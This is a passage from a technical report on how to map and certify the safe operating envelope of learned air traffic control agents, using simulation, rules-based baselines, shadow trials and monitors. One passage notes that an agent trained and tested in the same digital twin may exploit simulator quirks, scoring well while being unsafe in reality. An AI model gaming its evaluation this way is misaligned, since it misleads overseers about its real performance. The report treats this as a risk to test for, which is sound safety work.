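| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
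| PlanTF (imitation) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The planners' ranking reversed on the hard scenarios, although the planners themselves had not changed. A tester who used only the IDM traffic would therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion about which planner was better.

The new traffic is probably more realistic than IDM's, since its distribution of times to collision matches the recordings much better. But it may favour planners that imitate recorded drivers. The human driver's recorded route scores far higher in it, which suggests that the simulated cars now behave much as they did in the recordings. PDM-Closed also kept its lead on the random scenarios. Running the comparison in more than one kind of simulated traffic would help testers see whether a result depends on the traffic.

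### What makes a good baseline

A learned agent looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. In reactive traffic, Flow Planner beats IDM by six points but loses to PDM-Closed by nine, so its developers could report a clear success or a clear failure depending on the baseline they chose. Even PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so beating it in a scenario that requires a lane change means little. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents RAD, a planner without PDM-Closed's fixed structure, and reports that it does significantly better. Beating one set of rules doesn't show that an agent is better than the best rules someone could write.

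A weak baseline also hides defects. If the rules-based agent in the example had also failed the 12 scenarios that only the learned agent failed, both agents would have failed 24 scenarios instead of 12. The testers might then have dismissed the additional 12 as impossible and missed the learned agent's defects.

Shared inputs can similarly hide errors. In Bluebird's twin, any agent can use the same trajectory predictor. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its predicted rate of descent is off by an average of 566 feet per minute. That error is much smaller than the industry-standard model's, but it is still large. Over two minutes, it would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum. Two agents that relied on the same prediction could both fail, and the testers might blame the scenario.

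To compare the two agents' decisions fairly, a tester must give both the same information, but finding faults in that information requires a baseline that gets it from another source. The simplest solution is to run both comparisons. If both agents fail a scenario, but it becomes easy for one of them when that agent receives the true wind or a better prediction, the problem is in the shared input.

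A rules-based agent isn't an independent check if its developers tuned the rules on the test exercises. They may have added a rule for the exact conflict in exercise 17, in which case passing that exercise wouldn't show that simple rules can handle that kind of traffic. To avoid this, developers should freeze the rules before anyone generates the test scenarios.

The learned agent can also contain rules. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves out planners that rely heavily on rules to correct their output, because their scores don't isolate what the learned part can do. Developers need the score without the corrections to improve a policy, but testers mapping an envelope have to measure the complete agent that will enter the trial. If the agent's safety filter uses the same rules as the baseline, agreement between the agent and the baseline is weaker evidence.

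### Hawk as the baseline

Hawk, Bluebird's rules-based agent, is the obvious baseline, and it meets some of these conditions. It has the same information as Falcon and chooses from the same instructions, so Bluebird has already shown that two very different agents can work through one interface.

Hawk, the rules-based agent, is not yet a strong baseline, because it had still not passed Safety in August 2025. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Bluebird's rules-based agent, presumably Hawk, as following fixed, reactive rules and simulating only a short time ahead, and warns that without a longer look ahead, solving one conflict can create a worse one later. A learned agent could therefore beat Hawk in busy traffic simply because Hawk plans poorly there.

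A scenario that Hawk handles soundly and the learned agent fails is more informative than the reverse, because it shows that the learned agent has missed something even an unfinished set of rules can do. If Hawk fails and the learned agent passes, the testers learn mainly that the scenario was solvable.

The word "soundly" matters because Hawk often failed to ensure separation in its examination runs without ever losing it. Unless the scoring also checks for fail-safe instructions, testers could miss a weakness that both agents share, because nobody looks for problems in the "both pass" group.

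Hawk's results on its practice exercises also can't show how well it would do elsewhere because, as Carvell and colleagues explain, its rules draw partly on instructors' comments about those exercises. The exercises are still useful for finding errors in the learned agent, but a fair comparison needs new scenarios from the twin's generator and a fixed version of Hawk.

The published learned policies would limit the comparison further, because none of them can both turn aircraft and change their level. Hawk can do both, so it might solve a conflict with a climb that a turn-only policy could not give. That scenario would reveal a limit of the policy's design, which belongs on the map, but not a mistake in what the policy learned. To find such mistakes, the testers could restrict Hawk to turns and compare it with Carvell and colleagues' avoidance policy on a few hundred new two-aircraft scenarios.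 That policy rarely lost separation in Carvell and colleagues' own tests, so the testers would need harder scenarios to find many differences.

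## Does a map made in simulation hold in the field?

Every success rate on the map so far and the comparison with Hawk come from a simulator. If the simulated aircraft climb too predictably or the simulated pilots respond too quickly, the testers can follow every step correctly and still draw the boundary in the wrong place.

### How a small error moves the boundary

Suppose two aircraft fly at 450 knots at the same level on tracks that cross at a right angle. When the first reaches the crossing point, the second is 7.2 nautical miles short of it. Their closest distance is 7.2/√2, or 5.09 miles, so the run is a success. If the second aircraft is really a quarter of a mile further along, which is two seconds of flight, the closest distance is 4.91 miles and the run is a failure.

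The effect on a whole cell of the map depends on how many of its runs are this close to the limit, and most are not. With four aircraft in still air, the invented agent succeeds in 99.2% of simulated runs. Suppose the closest distance between any two aircraft in those runs follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 7.4 miles and a standard deviation of 1 mile. If real distances are a quarter of a mile shorter on average, the success rate falls to 98.4%, which almost doubles the failure rate and puts the cell below the 99% requirement.

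The simulator can also have the right average but too little variation. If the real standard deviation is 1.1 miles instead of 1, the success rate is 98.5%, and the cell fails again. Comparing only average positions would not reveal this error.

On the agent's success curve for still air, each additional aircraft lowers the log-odds of success by 0.8. If the odds of failure are k times higher in the field than in the simulator, the boundary therefore moves down by ln(k)/0.8 aircraft. When k is 2, it moves from 4.3 aircraft to 3.4, so the limit drops from four aircraft to three. When k is 10, the limit drops to one. This assumes that k is the same everywhere on the map. If k increased with the wind, the boundary would also change shape.

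### Where the errors come from

The first source is how simulated aircraft fly. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* compares predicted and real descents of Boeing 737-800s. The predicted airspeed is off by 17 knots on average, versus 23 for the industry-standard model. Over two minutes, a 17-knot error puts an aircraft at least half a nautical mile from its predicted position.

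That figure measures how well the twin predicts individual flights. Measuring a success rate only requires the twin to produce slow and fast descents as often as they really occur. The researchers tested this by comparing how long simulated and real aircraft take to reach the bottom of their descent. The share of aircraft that have finished descending by any given time differs by at most about 16 percentage points between the two groups. When both sets of times are sorted from shortest to longest and paired in order, they differ by 32 seconds on average. In that time, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses more than the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum. Keane and colleagues have not set a pass mark for these measures. For now, they look at whether the distributions appear similar and whether newer versions of the model do better.

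Data errors are another source. An aircraft at 450 knots travels three quarters of a mile between radar updates, so one missed update can matter more than the quarter-mile error in the example. Records of controllers' instructions also contain mistakes. NATS's systems sometimes log "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The Bluebird team corrects these entries by checking the radar data for when the aircraft began to descend.

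The twin also simplifies some instructions. It treats a minimum speed as an exact speed, and it does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or instructions that take effect later. A tester can't map how the agent handles traffic that needs either one.

An aircraft that starts a turn ten seconds late flies another 1.25 miles in the wrong direction. A simulated test may include only the pilot's delay, but in an advisory trial the controller also has to read the agent's recommendation, decide whether to accept it and say it over the radio. If that takes 12 seconds, the tested pilot delays of 5 to 30 seconds become total delays of 17 to 42 seconds in the trial, and the map wouldn't cover those above 30 seconds.

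The people around the agent also behave differently in reality. When the twin simulates one sector, the aircraft outside it usually repeat what they did on the day of the recording. If the agent hands over an aircraft three minutes late, the neighbouring traffic in the twin does not change, but in reality the next sector's controller might have to rearrange it.

An advisory trial also differs from simulation because the supervising controller can reject some of the agent's recommendations. Suppose the agent plans to turn one aircraft and climb another, and the controller accepts only the turn. The traffic is now in a state the agent would not have produced alone and may never have met in its tests. Testers can prepare for this by randomly rejecting, delaying or changing some of the agent's instructions in the simulator and measuring how much the success rate drops.

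### How Bluebird builds the case for its twin

Keane and colleagues have drawn up an assurance case for the twin. Its top-level claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses of training and testing agents in London's en route airspace and the college's training sector. The case groups 11 more specific claims into four strands of argument.

| Strand | What the team has to show |
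|---|---|
| Data | The records are relevant, complete and correct |
| Virtual environment | The twin represents the records properly, replays them accurately and generates realistic new scenarios |
| Trajectory predictor | Predictions match the college's simulator and real flights, and their uncertainty is realistic |
| Agents | The connection to the twin is reliable, and testers can measure an agent's performance and understand its plans |

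Each strand relies on the one before it. The team compares its data with the real world, the replay with the data, and the predictions with the replay. This helps locate the cause of an error. If an aircraft is already in the wrong place when the twin replays a recording, the predictor didn't cause the error.

The case requires the twin to be accurate in each part of its domain as well as overall, so it makes separate claims for climbs and descents and for each common type of aircraft. It also tests the twin's uncertainty estimates. A 95% range for an aircraft's future position should contain the real position 95% of the time. This test is particularly useful for mapping an envelope, because a twin whose ranges are too narrow simulates too few of the unusual flights that cause failures.

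The researchers do not yet claim that the twin has passed. Their assurance case sets out the evidence they need and the thresholds it must meet. It covers only accuracy and fidelity, and they say operational use would require a safety case with stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of extreme errors instead of averages.

Another open question is whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agents. Keane and colleagues assume so, but acknowledge that the two could interact in unexpected ways. The risk is greater for a reinforcement-learning agent, because it trains in the same twin that later tests it. If simulated aircraft always start turning a little too quickly, the agent may learn to time its turns too late for real aircraft. It would still do very well when tested in the twin, so the tests would not reveal the problem.

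### Replaying the trainees' exercises

The most detailed published check covers the three exercises that Bluebird used to examine Hawk and Falcon. Carvell and colleagues took logs of human trainees doing the same exercises on the college's simulator. They gave the twin the same starting positions, winds and instructions, then compared where the aircraft went in each.

An aircraft counted as acceptable if its error never exceeded 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically. College instructors suggested these thresholds and considered smaller differences unlikely to change which aircraft come into conflict.

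| Exercise | Trainee runs | Aircraft within the thresholds | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 miles | 37 feet |

The third examination exercise has the smallest average horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the thresholds, so a low average doesn't rule out a few large errors. The researchers checked each of these aircraft to confirm that its error would not add or remove a conflict. The twin's developers made a similar comparison for the 31 practice exercises, and the average errors were well below the thresholds in every one. But each average covered all the aircraft and runs in an exercise, so it could hide exceptions like those in the third examination.

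The check provides good evidence that the examination in the twin presents the same problems as the one at the college, but much weaker evidence of where a boundary lies. The thresholds are half the separation minimum, so if two aircraft are each 2.5 miles out of position, a five-mile gap could become a collision. Typical errors are far smaller, but even an error of a quarter of a mile, about the average in the first two exercises, was enough to change the result in the crossing example.

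The replay also compares one simulator with another. The college's simulator has its own method of predicting how aircraft move, and the Bluebird team reproduced that method with access to its code. A close match shows that they copied it well, but doesn't show whether real aircraft fly that way. Carvell and colleagues also left out unfinished runs, aircraft that never entered the sector, and aircraft that received instructions the twin's agents don't use.

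Another limitation is that the instructions came from trainees, who would make far fewer small corrections than Bluebird's published avoidance policy does. The twin could reproduce a trainee's three or four turns accurately and still mispredict how an aircraft responds to forty small ones.

The published comparison of real descending 737-800s uses one week of traffic from July 2019. According to Keane and colleagues, the predictor's training data came from July to September that year. The week is therefore a poor test of whether the predictor works in winter winds or with airlines' procedures in 2026.

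### The shadow trial

A trial on live traffic would provide more recent evidence. Karp and Iannotta report that preparations for it began with recorded traffic. An agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers directed the sector above it and then commented on the agent's work. The Alan Turing Institute called the results promising. The controllers also helped improve the digital twin by pointing out, for example, that aircraft would not have entered a sector the way it showed, or that a sector was the wrong shape. Comparing aircraft positions might not reveal such mistakes.

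As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report that the live shadow trial planned for this year has taken place. NATS's page *Project Bluebird* describes agents that learn from historical data and doesn't mention a live trial. Richard Cannon's interview for CANSO refers to an agent's "live trial", but this seems to mean the simulator assessment that the agent failed. The trial may have happened without an announcement.

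If the trial goes ahead, it will test some parts of the map much better than others. The traffic, radar data and data delays will be real, but no real aircraft will follow the agent's instructions, so the effects of those instructions will still be simulated. Once the agent turns a digital aircraft whose real counterpart the controller left alone, the two follow different paths, and no radar track can show whether the turn would have worked.

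This also makes the planned comparison with human controllers unfair, because the controllers' results come from real flights and the agent's come from the twin. Testers can correct for this by running the controllers' recorded instructions through the twin. Simulation errors would then affect both sides, as in the paired comparisons with a rules-based agent. The difference between the controllers' simulated and real results would also help measure the twin's error.

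Live data could make the twin less accurate in some ways. For past traffic, it can use winds that meteorologists reconstructed afterwards from observations, but during a live trial it has only forecasts. Wind errors matter most near the boundary of the agent's envelope. With four aircraft, the invented agent meets the 99% requirement in winds up to about 20 knots. If the forecast were 15 knots and the actual wind 30, the agent would be outside its envelope without anyone knowing. Keane and colleagues plan to check the live stream against the historical records for the same period once those are available.

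### Balloons over the Pacific

Other fields have already deployed simulation-trained controllers in the real world. Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. These balloons can't propel themselves sideways, so they change altitude to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Bellemare, Candido, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a chosen point. Every three minutes, it decides whether the balloon should rise, sink or stay at the same altitude.

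Reconstructions of past weather are too coarse to include many local wind variations, so the researchers added random ones to the simulated winds. The controller therefore trained on many plausible versions of the same day. It also received an estimate of how uncertain the wind was at each altitude, so it could learn when to trust a forecast.

The researchers compared the learned controller with StationSeeker, the hand-written algorithm that Loon already used. Roughly speaking, StationSeeker looks for winds that blow towards the target when the balloon is far away and for slow winds when it is close. The learned controller did better in simulation. The researchers also examined how performance changed with the difficulty of the winds, since no controller can hold a balloon in place when the wind blows the same way at every altitude.

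A 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific then compared how well the learned controller and StationSeeker kept balloons near the same point. The learned controller kept its balloons within range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for StationSeeker, so it reduced the time out of range by a quarter. It also used slightly less power to change altitude.

The simulator had correctly predicted which controller would do better, which is easier than predicting where either one will fail. An error in the simulated winds affects both controllers, so it may leave their ranking unchanged while making both success rates wrong. To check a competence boundary, the researchers would need to compare simulated and real success rates separately in easy, moderate and difficult winds. An experiment in one place and one season covers only some of these. Results from successive hours are also related, because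 a balloon that is out of range now will probably still be out of range in an hour.

Loon could also test its controller in the field because a balloon that drifts away can often return later. Testers can't find the limits of an air traffic agent's competence by letting real aircraft lose separation.

### Fighter aircraft

Military programmes have taken learned agents into flight with a pilot on board as a safeguard. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a tournament of simulated dogfights in 2020. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. But the simulation gave the agent perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor can provide.

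DARPA's programme tested its agents in simulators of increasing fidelity before they flew. In December 2022, the agents began to control the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can be programmed to handle like other aircraft. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said afterwards that the flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulated results. DARPA did not publish how large these differences were.

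By September 2023, the programme had completed 21 test flights, and an agent had flown dogfights against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. According to DARPA, the safety pilots in the X-62A never had to take over during these dogfights. The agency did not disclose who won.

These flights show that a learned agent can control a real fighter in demanding manoeuvres, but they can't confirm a simulated success rate. Even if one frozen agent had completed all 21 flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 13%. In fact, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, which was sensible for developing the agents but meant that the flights tested a series of different systems rather than the envelope of a single one.

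The US Air Force has since begun to modify ordinary F-16s for similar tests, in a programme called VENOM. With more aircraft, testers could run the same frozen agent on several of them and see how much its performance varies.

Saab and the defence company Helsing flew a learned agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D, and the testers varied the starting distances and speeds. These variations could have produced a small map of where Centaur was competent, but the companies' announcement gave no success rates from simulation or flight.

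### How far to narrow the map

The right discount for a simulated limit depends on the simulator's errors and on how quickly the agent's success rate falls near the boundary. None of these cases supports a standard discount, such as removing 20% from every limit.

Testers can estimate it by building those errors into the simulator. They run the same frozen agent in several altered versions, each with a plausible error, and keep only the cells where the agent meets the requirement in every version. The table gives the invented agent's success rate in each version in still air, using the same assumptions about distance as before.

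| Aircraft | Original simulator | Distances 0.25 miles shorter | Standard deviation 10% larger | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 97.5% |

Either error alone lowers the limit from four aircraft to three, and both together lower it to two. Testing the errors only one at a time would therefore make the envelope too large, just as changing one condition at a time did earlier.

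This method needs a realistic size for each error. For Bluebird, replaying trainee exercises could provide one for the training sector, but a real London sector requires comparisons with recent flights there. If testers don't know how large an error could be, they should use a pessimistic value. They should also remove any condition that the simulator can't represent, such as traffic in holding patterns, because there is no simulated result to adjust.

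### Correcting the map during the trial

The trial would provide too few runs to correct the map by counting the agent's successes. Suppose the agent shadows one sector for eight hours a day on 20 days, which makes 320 half-hour periods. If these were independent and all successful, they would support a failure rate below 1% across the trial as a whole. But a map of 100 cells would get only about three runs per cell, as few as in the examination.

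The trial provides far more evidence about the simulator. Radar records the track of every flight through the sector, so the testers can feed the controllers' actual instructions into the simulator and measure how far its predicted tracks are from the recorded ones. UK controllers handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day, as Karp and Iannotta report, so even one sector would soon supply enough flights to check the simulator separately for each common aircraft type.

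Suppose the testers allowed for an average error of a quarter of a mile, but the error for descending aircraft turns out to be half a mile. They should immediately remove the cells that depend on descents, then correct the simulator and run the frozen agent again on new scenarios. They should also test the corrected simulator on days they did not use to correct it. They should consider adding the cells back only after completing these steps.

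If the agent uses the twin's trajectory predictor to make decisions, the testers have to leave the agent's copy unchanged when they correct the simulator, or they would be testing a different agent.

Even a well-corrected simulator will be most reliable for the kinds of instruction controllers already give, because only those have real tracks to compare. Unusual tactics remain untested until an advisory trial, when real pilots carry out some of the agent's recommendations. The testers could start the trial with only familiar instructions, such as a single turn or a climb to a safe intermediate level, and add others after comparing real responses with simulated ones.

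## How are the results turned into written limits for a trial?

The trial needs one document that lists when the agent may make recommendations and when it may not, because a controller can't supervise the agent using separate success rates, examination reports and comparison tables. Before writing it, the testers have to decide what to do when their results disagree.

The three methods measure how often the agent fails, how sound its technique is, and which of its failures simple rules would have avoided, so averaging their results would be a mistake. A workable rule is to add a region to the envelope only on the evidence of fresh random runs, but to allow its removal for a confirmed defect from any source.

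### When the results disagree

Suppose the invented agent passes its probe runs, but an instructor objects that it clears aircraft to climb straight through the level of crossing traffic and relies on them climbing at the usual rate. The pass and the objection can both be right, because the testers counted only losses of separation, while the instructor judged whether the agent had ensured separation. The testers should keep the region out of the envelope until they have rescored the saved runs for ensured separation.

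An objection to an agent's style needs a different response. An unorthodox style, like that of Bluebird's optimisation-based agent Falcon, does no harm in a shadow trial because nobody carries out the agent's decisions. Before an advisory trial, the testers should measure in the simulator whether controllers can judge unorthodox recommendations quickly enough.

Suppose the agent passes its examination, but a search finds a pocket of starting positions with four aircraft in light wind where it fails 50 of 60 runs. The testers should check that these scenarios are realistic and solvable and, if they are, exclude the pocket from the trial. The pass doesn't count against this finding, because the examination was unlikely to include the pocket. If traffic enters it in 3 of every 10,000 half-hour periods, three ordinary half-hour exercises have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

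The hardest case to argue is an agent that beats the baseline overall but fails where simple rules succeed. In the earlier comparison, the learned agent had 12 such failures, nine of which involved one aircraft catching up with another. The testers should exclude overtaking traffic from the agent's limits, because in an advisory trial a human controller can handle it without either agent. A developer could reasonably say that the learned agent is still the better choice, and that would be true if the trial had to use one of the two agents for all traffic.

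The rules-based agent could take over whenever one aircraft catches up with another. That could work well, but the combination needs its own competence map because it can fail in ways that neither agent does alone, for example when control passes between them halfway through a conflict.

The testers should decide in advance what counts as a defect, because these rules could shrink the envelope to nothing if every doubt counted. If a plan of 628 runs allows two failures, a single failure is no reason to exclude a region, although the testers should still find out what happened.

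### A record for the example agent

Suppose the testers have finished their work on the invented agent. They allowed for errors in the simulator by running the final tests in an altered version, in which distances are a quarter of a mile shorter and vary 10% more. Their record might begin like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | Policy 12 with wrapper 3, and a digital fingerprint of each file |
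| Simulator | Version 8, altered as described |
| Task | Keep all aircraft in one sector 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart for thirty minutes |
| Required success rate | 99%, at 95% confidence |
| Conditions varied | 2 to 10 aircraft, crossing angles of 0 to 150 degrees, speed differences of 0 to 150 knots, wind of 0 to 120 knots, total response delays of 5 to 45 seconds |
| Conditions held fixed | Complete radar data, no storms, no holding patterns |
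| How the testers drew scenarios | Traffic patterns at random from recorded days, wind evenly across its range |
| Comparison | 94% success on 400 shared scenarios, against 88% for the rules-based agent; 12 failures where the rules succeeded, nine of them with overtaking traffic |
| Assessor's remarks | Satisfactory in all four competences over three exercises; turns late when one aircraft slowly catches another |
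| Owner | A named safety manager |
| Expires | After twelve months, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The response delays go up to 45 seconds because they include both the controller's delay and the pilot's. The assessor's remark about late turns matches the comparison result, so two methods point to the same weakness.

The second part of the record gives each region a status.

| Region | Runs | Failures | Status |
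|---|---|---|---|
| 2 aircraft crossing at 30 to 150 degrees, wind up to 120 knots | 10,000 | 73 | Shown competent |
| One aircraft catching up with another | 200 | 44 | Shown deficient |
| The pocket with 4 aircraft in light wind | 60 | 50 | Shown deficient |
| 6 aircraft in still air | 500 | 42 | Shown deficient |
| 3 aircraft in still air | 1,000 | 14 | Not tested enough |
| More than 10 aircraft, head-on traffic, missed radar updates, holding patterns | 0 | – | Not tested |

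As before, L(x) is the lower confidence bound on the success rate, and U(x) is the matching upper bound. A region is competent if L(x) is at least 99% and deficient if U(x) is below 99%. Everything else counts as not tested, including regions with too few runs to decide. With two aircraft, 73 failures in 10,000 runs put the failure rate below about 0.9%, so that region counts as competent. With three aircraft, 14 failures in 1,000 runs fit any failure rate from about 0.9% to 2.2%. The true rate could be above or below the 1% limit, so that region counts as not tested. The testers claim competence for only one region, so they don't need to correct for multiple claims.

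The outcome is disappointing because a London sector with only two aircraft is probably too quiet for a useful advisory trial. But the agent could still shadow live traffic outside its envelope, and the testers could use the radar tracks to help check whether their allowance for simulator errors was too large. If it was, they might be able to raise the limit to three or four aircraft without changing the agent.

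### Why deficient and untested regions need separate labels

The record separates deficient regions from untested ones, even though the agent has to stay silent in both, because they require different follow-up. Developers have to repair the agent or accept the limit in a deficient region, while an untested region may only need more tests. It also helps a controller to know that the agent has been shown to handle overtaking traffic poorly but has not been tested on holding patterns.

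The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 similarly sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). Verification concentrates on known unsafe scenarios and on finding where they become safe. Validation looks for unsafe scenarios that nobody has identified yet. In the example record, the deficient rows are known and unsafe. The untested rows are unknown, and some may be safe.

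"Shown competent" is only a claim about a success rate, so it doesn't fully match the standard's "known safe", which is a judgement about hazards. An agent with a 99% success rate can still fail in one of every hundred half-hour periods, and no controller would call that safe without supervision.

### What cancels the record

Retraining the policy, editing the wrapper or changing the format of its inputs cancels every row. Other changes cancel only some rows. For example, a new route through the sector cancels the results for traffic that uses it. Before the trial, the testers can list which changes cancel which rows, so that nobody has to argue about it under time pressure.

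Richard and colleagues suggest similar screening rules for agents in military command systems, along with plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance. They recommend that any uncertainty the tests can't remove should have an owner and an expiry condition. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly replaying a sample of live inputs through it. This is especially easy with a frozen policy that has no memory, because the copy and the agent in the trial should produce the same action probabilities for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger difference means somebody has changed the software without declaring it.

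### The documents around the record

A model card is a standard summary of a trained model. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, it covers the agent's architecture, training, performance, known limitations and intended use. A short version of the record belongs there, because an auditor who has never seen the agent can start with the card. However, a model card may describe the neural network without the software around it. Richard and colleagues cite a recommendation to write system cards instead, which document the whole system. The card for the invented agent has to include the wrapper.

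The case study also recommends keeping an audit trail, which is an unalterable log of design decisions, changes to the reward, training settings and test results. This helps an investigator find out why the agent behaves as it does. If the agent turns late in overtaking traffic, the investigator might find in the log that someone raised the penalty for frequent instructions two versions earlier.

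The declared domain states where the designers intend the agent to operate, and neither a card nor a table of test results can replace that statement. If the designers declare "this sector, at all hours", the record shows that they have evidence for only a small part of that domain.

The assurance case gives the reasons for believing that the test results apply to the trial. For the invented agent, its claim could be that policy 12 keeps two crossing aircraft apart in at least 99% of half-hour periods in the trial sector, with the 10,000 runs as evidence. Richard and colleagues think the argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the weakest part for the agents they study, because a file of claims and test results can look convincing even if nobody has examined how the results relate to the claims.

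The tests have to match reality in four ways, which the testers can check one at a time. The tested system has to be the one in the trial, which the testers can confirm with the fingerprints. The test conditions have to resemble the real ones, which depends on the simulator. The sampled scenarios have to represent real traffic, which depends on how the testers drew them. The score has to measure what people care about. In the example, this last match is weak because the score counts only losses of separation and the claim does not cover ensuring separation.

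### Criteria for starting, pausing and stopping

The record doesn't cover what to do when conditions change, so the trial also needs written criteria. The case study calls for entry and exit criteria, escalation paths, incident procedures and regular reviews. In its scenario, an oversight board decides whether to continue, change or halt the trial, with a dedicated safety officer and observers from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). But the case study leaves open who has the authority to halt the trial and on what grounds, and notes that there is no precedent.

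For an advisory trial of the invented agent, the criteria might look like this:

| Decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Start | The record is valid, the live data pass their checks, and the controllers have practised with the deficient regions in the simulator |
| Switch recommendations off | A third aircraft is due within five minutes, the forecast wind exceeds 105 knots, one aircraft is catching another, or radar data are more than 12 seconds old |
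| Halt the trial | A fingerprint doesn't match, an accepted recommendation leads to a loss of separation, or the seventh failure occurs |
| Finish | The planned periods are complete and the board has reviewed them |

The limit of seven failures assumes that the trial includes 320 half-hour periods inside the envelope. If the agent fails in 1% of them, the testers should expect about three failures, and there is only a 4% chance of seven or more. Seven failures would therefore be good evidence that the agent is worse than the record indicates. The supervising controller will prevent most of these failures, so the testers have to count them by simulating the agent's rejected recommendations in the digital twin.

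The rate at which controllers reject recommendations is harder to use. A sharp rise probably means something has gone wrong, but a very low rate could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the controller has stopped checking. Richard and colleagues advise recording each rejection and the reason for it, because approval rates also rise as approval becomes routine. To find out which explanation is right, the testers could add some deliberately bad recommendations in the simulator and count how many the controller catches.

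### What the regulators ask for

The UK has no established route for approving a reinforcement-learning agent for live air traffic control, as the case study acknowledges. The CAA set out five general principles in *Building Trust in AI* (2024). One example in a CAA summary of these principles is clear documentation of how AI makes air traffic routing recommendations. An envelope record would support that aim, but the example doesn't specify a required success rate or a format.

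In *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter to three government ministers, the CAA's chair writes that the authority will apply its existing outcome-based rules to AI and intends to publish initial guidance early in 2027. During 2026/27, the CAA is also mapping how the industry uses AI and looking for gaps and overlaps in regulation. Anyone starting a trial in late 2026 would therefore have to justify it under general safety rules.

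EASA is more specific. In its summary for a September 2026 conference, it asks for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use). It also wants the amount of evidence to reflect the risk and how much people rely on the system. On that principle, a shadow trial needs less evidence than an advisory one.

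EASA is stricter about coverage. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, its current guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the learned component's operational design domain, with no critical gaps. No finite set of runs can cover every point in a continuous space, so developers need an argument about the points between the tested ones. The untested rows in the example record would be gaps, and the simplest fix would be to remove them from the declared domain.

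The rules that might apply to air traffic control are unfinished. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September summary lists only the first proposal.

### A similar proposal for military command

Richard and colleagues' August 2026 paper describes something close to an operational envelope. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the evidence can't support broad claims about how AI agents will behave in military command and control. Narrower claims are still possible if the methods for testing them mature. One such claim would apply only within a "bounded mission envelope", in which commanders trust an agent for a particular role, such as giving advice, in a particular context. Testers would declare the envelope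 in advance, sample scenarios from it and report how much of it they covered.

The idea comes from automated driving, and the researchers see two obstacles to transferring it to the battlefield. Battlefield conditions are much harder to describe in advance than the weather, road types and speeds that a road vehicle's designers can list, and an enemy may deliberately push the agent outside its limits. Air traffic control is closer to driving in both respects.

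The paper excludes classical machine learning, so its proposal doesn't directly cover a small frozen policy. It also leaves the acceptable level of risk to whoever authorises the system. A carefully written military envelope could therefore still allow an agent that fails too often.

To enforce such limits, the paper suggests checking high-consequence actions against formal rules before the agent can carry them out. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) similarly refers to safety monitors that developers build with traditional techniques to bound a system's overall behaviour. Such monitors are attractive because engineers can inspect and test them in the usual way, even if they can't do that with the network being monitored.

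### Enforcing the limits with range checks

The simplest monitor compares measurable conditions with the limits in the record. It might count the aircraft in the sector, read the wind forecast and check the age of the latest radar data. If any value is outside its limit, the monitor hides the agent's recommendations and shows the controller the reason.

The limits need a margin because measurements have errors. The example record covers winds up to 120 knots, but if forecasts can be 15 knots too low, the program should switch off at a forecast of 105. It must also switch off early enough for the controller to prepare. Richard and colleagues note that people who have been monitoring a system need time to understand the situation again before they can intervene, and that the time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over. If the program switched off only when the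 third aircraft entered the sector, the controller would have no time to prepare. Flight plans show arrivals in advance, so the program can switch off five minutes earlier.

Range checks work only for conditions that someone can measure during the trial. A program can detect overtaking traffic from positions and speeds, but it can't predict that a pilot will respond 50 seconds late. The testers have to vary such conditions randomly in the test runs, or narrow the other limits to allow for them.

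The program should also check the region as a whole instead of one condition at a time, because the limit on aircraft may have to fall as the wind rises.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

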